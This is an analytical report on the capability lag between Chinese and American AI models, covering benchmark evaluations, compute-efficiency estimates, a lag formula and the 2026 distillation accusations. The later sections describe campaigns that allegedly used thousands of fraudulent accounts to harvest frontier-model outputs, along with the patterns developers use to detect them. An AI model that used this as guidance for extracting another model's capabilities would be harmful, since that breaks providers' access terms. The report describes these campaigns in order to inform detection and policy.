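The July evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, so GLM-5.2's six-month lag isn't strictly comparable with DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 averaged 77% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 75%, a small difference given that CAISI matched them to frontier models released four months apart. Part of the apparent improvement probably comes from leaving out ARC-AGI-2.

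CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check it, and CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two countries it compares. But other testers have reached the same results. AISI and CAISI each found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. SemiAnalysis used four agentic benchmarks that aren't in CAISI's evaluation and also found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months.

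A more serious problem is the choice of follower. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, but in the same month Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which was only five months behind on Epoch AI's scores. CAISI's estimate of eight months is fair for DeepSeek V4 Pro across a broad range of work, but it is probably too long for the best Chinese model. A lag of about six months has better support, from CAISI's own July result, SemiAnalysis and the strict version of Epoch AI's average.

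### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out the answer. Without that instruction, the scores were 5–10% lower, enough to drop GLM-5.2 from level with the leaders to last place.

The number of tokens a model may use can matter even more. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex, when limited to two million tokens, had an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 3.1 hours. With a limit of ten million, that rose to 10.5 hours. CAISI set a limit of one million tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, using a tally that discounts the text a model reads.

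A low token limit distorts the estimated lag only if it holds back open-weight and closed models by different amounts. AISI checked this by raising its limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million and running its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

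Developers' own figures can instead understate the lag. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that all of Kimi K3's published scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. He puts the model at least four months behind, with six as his median guess.

The same number of tokens also costs more with some models than with others. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, so a comparison at equal cost might find a shorter lag than AISI did.

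In its July comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. The public can't use those versions, so GLM-5.2 is somewhat closer to what ordinary customers can get than to what the companies have.

### Why 3% is not a length of time

In CAISI's July results, scores on the three mathematics benchmarks were too close to the maximum to separate the models. Five of the models, from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Claude Mythos Preview, scored between 95% and 100% on all three. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, scored lower than GLM-5.2 on one of these benchmarks. On PortBench, the same five models scored between 42% and 80%.

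Flaws in a benchmark can keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the security benchmark CyberGym, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench. That result is more informative because CyberGym was probably already saturated, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague, according to Epoch AI's earlier *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

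Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% is the difference between two scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The same gap is 14% if one counts points missed instead of points earned. The 3% figure also covers only the best model from each country, and just three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

Even an exact score gap doesn't convert directly into time. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. At the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier, it is always 7 points less capable. On a test with the same slope as ARC-AGI, the ECI's equation then gives these scores:

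| Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 32 points | 6 months |
| 95% | 81% | 14 points | 6 months |
| 99% | 96% | 3 points | 6 months |

The score gap shrinks by nine-tenths even though the follower is just as far behind in time. The fall from 15% to 3% during 2026 could therefore mean that Chinese models were catching up, that LiveBench was becoming too easy, or both. Calculating the lag would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same questions.

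### Models that the public cannot use

Nearly all these estimates cover only released models. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu (Z.ai), argued at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that this hides part of the American lead. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models.

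Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model announced by Anthropic, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, was about three months ahead. People who thought the two models were equally good were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models had nearly reached the maximum score.

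The size of the lead that Mythos Preview concealed depends on the ability tested. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best public model in CAISI's comparison, scored 41%. On PortBench the difference was only two points, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond GPT-5.5 did better. Tang was right that the public couldn't see the best American model. His suggestion that the gap was widening is harder to support, because the hidden part of the lead would need to have grown, and that can't be shown from one restricted model.

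A restricted model also changes the date from which a lag is measured. Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview by scaling01's estimates, came out on 9 June 2026, so someone who follows only public models would measure the lag for that level of ability from that date. The lag of any model that later reached that level would be 63 days longer if measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 105 days longer if measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees already had a version of it.

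Leaders and followers both have unreleased models, and every developer takes some time to test a model before selling it. Comparing release dates therefore understates the lag only to the extent that leaders wait longer than followers. Long waits are not new, since SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. According to scaling01, more thorough safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the difference. Governments can also add to it. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

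People can disagree about when a follower has caught up with a restricted model, even when the starting date is known. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models had arrived with abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which was announced "five months ago". On the Cyber ECI, though, GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, when Z.ai presented GLM-5.3, gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed outside Anthropic. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less reliably.

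### Which estimate to use

For general ability, the best estimates combine many tests, including some that developers can't prepare for. CAISI's estimates come closest to this. Epoch AI's general averages of three and four months cover a similar range of abilities, but Epoch counts a near-tie as catching up.

A general figure for the lag is of little use to a business deciding whether a cheaper model will do. If the business mainly needs websites or routine code, the coding leaderboards, where Kimi K3 was close to the frontier or ahead of it, are a better guide than CAISI's estimate of eight months. If it wants software that can work alone for hours, AISI's results on simulated networks suggest the lag may be longer than average. A model may also be months behind at only some jobs. Epoch AI, for example, found open-weight models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly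 from photographs.

People who defend computer systems need the cyber estimates, and planning on AISI's four months is safer than planning on the longer figures. A model that can do the difficult part of an operation is enough for an attacker, even if it can't run the whole operation alone.

Governments can't work out from any of these numbers how far ahead their own companies are. For that, they would need to know when each company and its competitors first had a model with a given ability in-house.

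## How do followers catch up with less computing power?

Followers catch up mainly because training a model to a given level takes less compute every year, while followers' budgets grow. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two early examples. Training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price.

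Cheaper chips explain part of the 200-fold fall in ImageNet costs. A dollar buys about twice as much AI computation every two years, which accounts for a factor of about four over four years. Most of the rest comes from compute efficiency, which means that developers use better methods and data to reach the same result with less computation.

### Why leaders stay ahead as training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that developers with small budgets can reach abilities that once required large budgets. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which is about training with less data.

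Cheaper training spreads each ability to followers without removing the lead, because it also helps the leader. Suppose an ability appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. The developer with the most compute reaches it first, a mid-sized company reaches it after further improvements in training efficiency, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the same improvements have taken the large developer well beyond the threshold, often to abilities that nobody else has.

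The exception is tasks with an upper limit on performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods barely improve the leader's results but still help followers. Followers eventually catch up on such tasks, as they nearly have on high-school mathematics.

In the simplest version of this model, every developer's spending stays constant and all benefit equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues then drop both assumptions, and both changes favour the leader. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others and have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

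### How fast compute efficiency improves

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls range from about threefold a year to about 60-fold. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. The paper fits a scaling law to these results. This is an equation that links a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and amount of training data, and the paper adds terms that let each parameter and piece of data count for more every year. The compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months (with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months), which is a little under threefold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training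 that produces reasoning models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses broader capability scores and gets about sixfold a year. It relates a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. To find *b*, they subtracted the part of each frontier model's score that compute explains. They found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since *k* averaged 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

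The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone implies improvement by a factor of 4 per year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper's method is the most direct. The researcher chose a score on the Artificial Analysis index, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and drew a line through those models. Repeating this for different scores gave a median improvement of 16 times a year and a weighted average of 57 times, which the title rounds to 60.

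The average is sensitive to outliers. One score level implies an improvement of 30,000 times a year, because the first model to reach it, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. When a reader objected, the researcher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. MIRI's comparison of two Alibaba models also suggests a high rate. A Qwen3 model trained with about a tenth of the compute beat a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, which is equivalent to an improvement of roughly 40 times a year. The researcher's own estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

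The disagreement is partly about what to measure. MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. They include the help that existing models give to later ones, for example through distillation, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate. MIRI's figures probably overstate the real savings, because recent models are better tuned to benchmarks and because reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

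Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on a factor of about 10 a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. More recent work hasn't narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that sources still differ by an order of magnitude.

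Epoch AI thinks that much of the gain in efficiency comes from better training data. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two models' designs aren't different enough to explain that. This matters for followers because they can read about a new algorithm in a paper, but have to buy, build or copy the data.

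Some inventions also help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Together, these innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas Ho and colleagues' work implies a 22,000-fold improvement over those years. Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. According to figures Epoch AI took from these experiments, the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, the reduction is about 2.6 times smaller for a developer with a tenth of the compute. However, the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ operations,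 and today's largest models use more than 10²⁶.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose a leader trains a model with *R* times as much compute as a follower has on that date. A year later, the compute needed to match the model has fallen by a factor *g*, and the follower's budget has grown by a factor *c*. The shortfall has therefore shrunk by *g* × *c*. After *L* years it has shrunk by (*gc*) to the power *L*, and the follower draws level when that equals *R*:

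$$(gc)^L = R \quad \text{so} \quad L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln c}$$

Researchers commonly multiply the growth rate of computing power by the rate at which algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, combines cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms into a single growth rate for "effective compute" of about 10 times a year.

A reasonable round number for *R* is 10, and Ho and colleagues' cautious estimate of *g* is 3. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so *c* is 5. The shortfall then shrinks 15-fold a year, and the lag is 2.30 / (1.10 + 1.61) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. If the follower alone gains another factor of three, for example by distillation, the effective *R* drops to 3.3 and the lag to about five months.

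The table keeps *R* at 10 and *c* at 5 and changes only the estimate of efficiency.

| Source of *g* | Efficiency gain per year | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 10 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 5 months |

A twentyfold difference in *g* only halves the lag, because the formula uses logarithms. For the same reason, doubling the leader's advantage from 10 to 20 adds just three months in the base example. In that example, growing budgets help the follower catch up more than efficiency does. If the follower's budget stopped growing, the lag would rise from ten months to 25.

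The leader's later spending doesn't affect when the follower matches this model, but it does affect the lag behind the next one. If both budgets grow fivefold a year, *R* stays at 10 and the lag stays at ten months for each new model. If the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, each lag is longer than the last.

The formula also assumes that the follower learns of every improvement immediately and that improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' findings cast doubt on the second assumption. In the extreme case, where all the measured gains came from using the same methods at a larger scale, the follower would have to wait until its budget equalled the leader's old one, which would take ln 10 / ln 5 years, or 17 months.

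The formula also leaves out what developers need besides training compute, including experiments, data, skilled staff, safety testing and the computers that serve customers. It gives a lag of zero for two developers with equal budgets, although a training run takes months and the leading American companies still trail one another by weeks. MIRI's figures for *g* already include distillation, so adding a separate factor for it would count it twice.

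### How methods spread

A follower can match the leader's rate of efficiency improvement only if it learns what the leader has learned. Some of this knowledge spreads through papers, although leading companies now publish much less. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies. Followers can also reconstruct a method from hints in public announcements.

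Knowing that something is possible also helps followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one developer has succeeded, others are willing to put serious effort into the same idea. Google and DeepMind lacked conviction about the idea behind GPT-3, which helps explain their delay in matching it.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clear example of reconstruction. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, including that a single system predicted the three-dimensional structure from related protein sequences. It didn't know the exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind didn't publish until 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

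The copy, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, so its lower score doesn't prove that its methods were worse. Ho guesses, though, that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient.

OpenAI's o1 gave competitors a similar hint by showing how much a model gains from reasoning, and several had their own reasoning models within months. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the technique in about two weeks. If so, rediscovering the idea accounted for very little of the delay before rival products appeared.

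DeepSeek-R1 required much more than the idea of a reasoning model. Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked, so a developer needs a strong starting model and many problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had also developed its own efficient methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Even with these methods, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 70% of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 a year later. Ho thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

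R1 still used much less computing power than o1, which took perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative. If compute efficiency improved only threefold a year, a tenfold saving in computing power would take 25 months, but DeepSeek had roughly caught up after eight and a half. Either the estimate for o1 is far too high, or DeepSeek had help beyond the general trend in efficiency.

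Reasoning can't explain the difference, because o1 used it too. According to Epoch AI, it made early reasoning models about ten times more efficient on some science and mathematics tests. Without that gain, DeepSeek would have fallen much further behind, but the gain gave it no advantage over OpenAI.

### Can followers invent or imitate their way to the front?

Ho argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that to close a compute gap, a follower needs efficiency gains that the leader doesn't get. If an improvement makes both three times as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

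Followers may catch up by inventing more than leaders do. They have talented researchers, and a shortage of compute pushes them to find more efficient methods. A leader may also be reluctant to risk an untested method on a training run that costs many times more. Ho thinks the leader's advantages are greater. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas, and at a more realistic scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, historically, the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for local prices. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, produced the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

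Imitation looks more promising for followers, since the leading developer has more worth copying. But Ho points out that knowledge flows both ways. Leading companies read the academic literature, can study open-weight models as easily as anyone, and hire researchers from universities and smaller competitors. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't let them skip most of the research.

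For a sense of scale, Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. He admits that this isn't directly comparable with a saving in compute. The study is also weak evidence about AI, where one idea can cut the compute needed by a factor of ten.

Ho is probably right that innovation and spillovers aren't enough for a follower to catch up with a leader that has ten times the compute. But the lag stays constant if both sides gain equally, and followers need spillovers to match the leader's gains. Suppose a follower had to discover everything itself and became twice as efficient each year while the leader became three times as efficient. After two years, the follower's tenfold disadvantage in compute would be equivalent to a more than twentyfold one.

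### How the formula compares with observed lags

The base example gives a lag of ten months, but the observed lag is closer to six or seven. So the follower's compute disadvantage is less than tenfold, the compute needed to catch up falls by more than threefold a year, or followers get help that leaders don't.

Leaders' compute advantage in any one training run may be smaller than their advantage in total spending, because they spread their compute over more customers and experiments. With *R* at 5 instead of 10, the formula gives seven months. But Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months on what may have been an eleventh of the training compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, an elevenfold saving in training compute would take more than two years.

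If *R* is 10, the formula gives a six-month lag when compute efficiency improves about 20-fold a year, which matches the MIRI researcher's own estimate for catch-up. It gives the same lag when efficiency improves only threefold a year and the follower has a one-off 2.6-fold advantage. Which explanation is correct can't be determined from the length of the lag, and the two partly overlap, since a high catch-up rate may itself result from followers learning from leaders' models.

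Followers would need a larger one-off advantage if they can't start training until they have seen the leader's model. If training takes three of the six months, the advantage they need rises to a factor of about five. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times", which would be enough to explain a lag of this length.

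## How much of the catching up depends on copying leading models?

Copying leading models probably lets followers reach a given ability with several times less compute, although nobody has measured the saving for a full-sized model. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies collected answers from American models on a huge scale in 2026, but much less evidence of how far this improved their own models.

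### What followers collect

In distillation, a weaker model, called the student, learns from the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. Ho, of Epoch AI, points out that people use "distillation" loosely. In the original method, the student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model normally see only the finished text, so a competitor has to work from that.

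*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against such copying, describes several ways a follower can use a teacher model. The follower can have the teacher write new exercises and solutions, or collect its step-by-step reasoning, which shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The teacher can also remove errors from data the follower already has, or mark the student's attempts. Marking is valuable when work is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after it is rewritten in another programming language.

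Distillation is more efficient than trial and error because almost every reply from the teacher model is a usable example. In reinforcement learning, a student model learns little from a problem until it finds a solution. It might need about 1,000 attempts to solve a certain kind of problem once, while a good teacher can supply a full worked solution on request. After imitating enough of these solutions, the student might succeed once in ten attempts, so it has far more successes to learn from during reinforcement learning.

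Distilling a leading model takes little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, according to Epoch AI. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, that text would cost $160,000, while CNAS puts the cost of a training run for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that distils a leading model still has to pre-train its own, but the leading model's owner has already paid for the experiments and failed attempts behind the answers.

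### How much compute copying saves

The best public example is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Epoch AI gives these results, in percent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
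| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

(Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total.)

The largest student comes close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest still does well on MATH but very poorly on GPQA, which tests science. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above that, the largest student 37 points and the smallest fewer than nine.

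Ho also estimated that, compared with ordinary models, the students saved at least a hundredfold in pre-training compute on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. This large difference suggests the students had become good at particular kinds of problem, so neither figure reliably measures the saving in general ability. DeepSeek also owned the teacher, so it could use all of the teacher's reasoning. Competitors copying a closed model usually can't see that reasoning.

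Tests across a wider range of abilities suggest smaller savings. The Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the institute's method, so Ho treats a factor of six as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from larger ones and, judging by their speed, probably have several times fewer parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

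Ho guesses from these cases that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. He calls the evidence patchy, and the cases are hard to compare because the Olmo figure counts training tokens and the mini figure counts parameters. This uncertainty matters because, in the base example of the lag formula, a twofold saving would take three months off the ten-month lag and a sixfold saving would take off almost eight.

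### What doesn't transfer

The smaller a student model is, the narrower its range of abilities. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range. Facts seem to transfer worse than ways of working, and OpenAI's mini models often do badly on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilled reasoning helped student models with dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. This is compatible with Ho's view, since a student model could learn a general way to approach problems without learning all the facts it needs.

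Followers also can't skip reinforcement learning. Ho cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who argues that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings. A follower therefore has to build training environments and pay for the compute to run them. Distillation gives it a better model to start from and, if the leading model scores its answers during training, better grading.

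### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, Just Security reports.

That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese groups of copying American models in "industrial-scale campaigns".

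Anthropic published much larger figures in September. The daily averages in the last column are calculated from its totals.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
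| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives as "nearly 200 million". Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's but covers only two weeks, during which its daily traffic was more than three times Moonshot's average.

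Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown after Anthropic first noticed it. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. More than 120 million of the later total must therefore have come after 5 June or been left out of the first count.

Not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly did this almost 300,000 times in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

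On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

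The Korea Times reports that Beijing rejected the claims as unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Many do, but the agencies complained about unauthorised access to American models. DeepSeek broke no rule against such access when it distilled R1 into Qwen.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported it, although Google didn't name the companies responsible. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with its product plans. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

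Outsiders can't check most of this, because the account records are private. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that hold them back. The agencies' statement strengthens the case for the accusations if the agencies had evidence of their own. In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute still described the accusations as "contested allegations".

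Outsiders can't directly measure how much the companies gained from copying. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Nobody outside the companies has that data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models are strong in software engineering and weaker on abstract puzzles, but this doesn't settle the question. The companies could have copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or they could have concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

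CNAS argues instead that skilled companies in a very competitive market wouldn't use distillation unless it was worthwhile. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". But at these prices, distillation could be worthwhile even if it made only a small difference.

The volume of copied text is also a poor guide to the benefit. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS divides this total among the three companies and concludes that each share is larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train R1. Equal shares would be 8 to 21 times larger, but DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges, or less than 4 billion tokens by Lambert's estimate. The February figures are therefore much better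 evidence of heavy copying by MiniMax than by DeepSeek.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The article also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude. It doesn't prove that Moonshot collected the text itself, because conversations with Claude are common on the public internet.

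Moonshot denied the charge. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, an article for China's National Business Daily, quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers. He said K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and it was not a distilled copy of existing models. Moonshot says these changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Even the most cautious estimate of the whole industry's yearly gain is at least that large, so the changes can't explain how Moonshot kept up with far less compute. Huang also said a new training method halved costs. Even if that saving comes on top of the 2.5-fold gain, the combined fivefold gain is within the normal range of estimates for the industry's yearly gain.

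Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for the American claim, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The dates also make it unlikely that copying Fable explains much of K3's ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to improve the last stages of training but not to build a model of that size. The campaigns Anthropic described in September mainly targeted its older Opus models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, also accepted that distillation alone couldn't account for the model's performance.

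The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because a new architecture makes pre-training more efficient, while copied answers help mainly in the later stages of training. In November a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get, according to The Business Times. If that is right, Moonshot used distillation as well as its own inventions, but nobody has shown that distillation was the main reason for K3's success.

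### How developers restrict copying

Many American developers now hide their models' reasoning and show customers only a summary or the final answer. A competitor can still train on the answers, but not on the full reasoning behind them. Developers can also limit their best models to approved customers. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public.

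Detection relies on patterns, because a single request from a copier can look like one from an ordinary customer. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar requests that target one skill and come from coordinated accounts. Help Net Security reports that the agencies' warning signs include accounts that run day and night without normal pauses.

A developer that suspects copying can ban the accounts or make the answers less useful. The agencies recommend limiting the depth of the reasoning, varying the style or quietly passing requests to a weaker model. If the developer is wrong, an honest customer could pay for the best model and unknowingly get a worse one.

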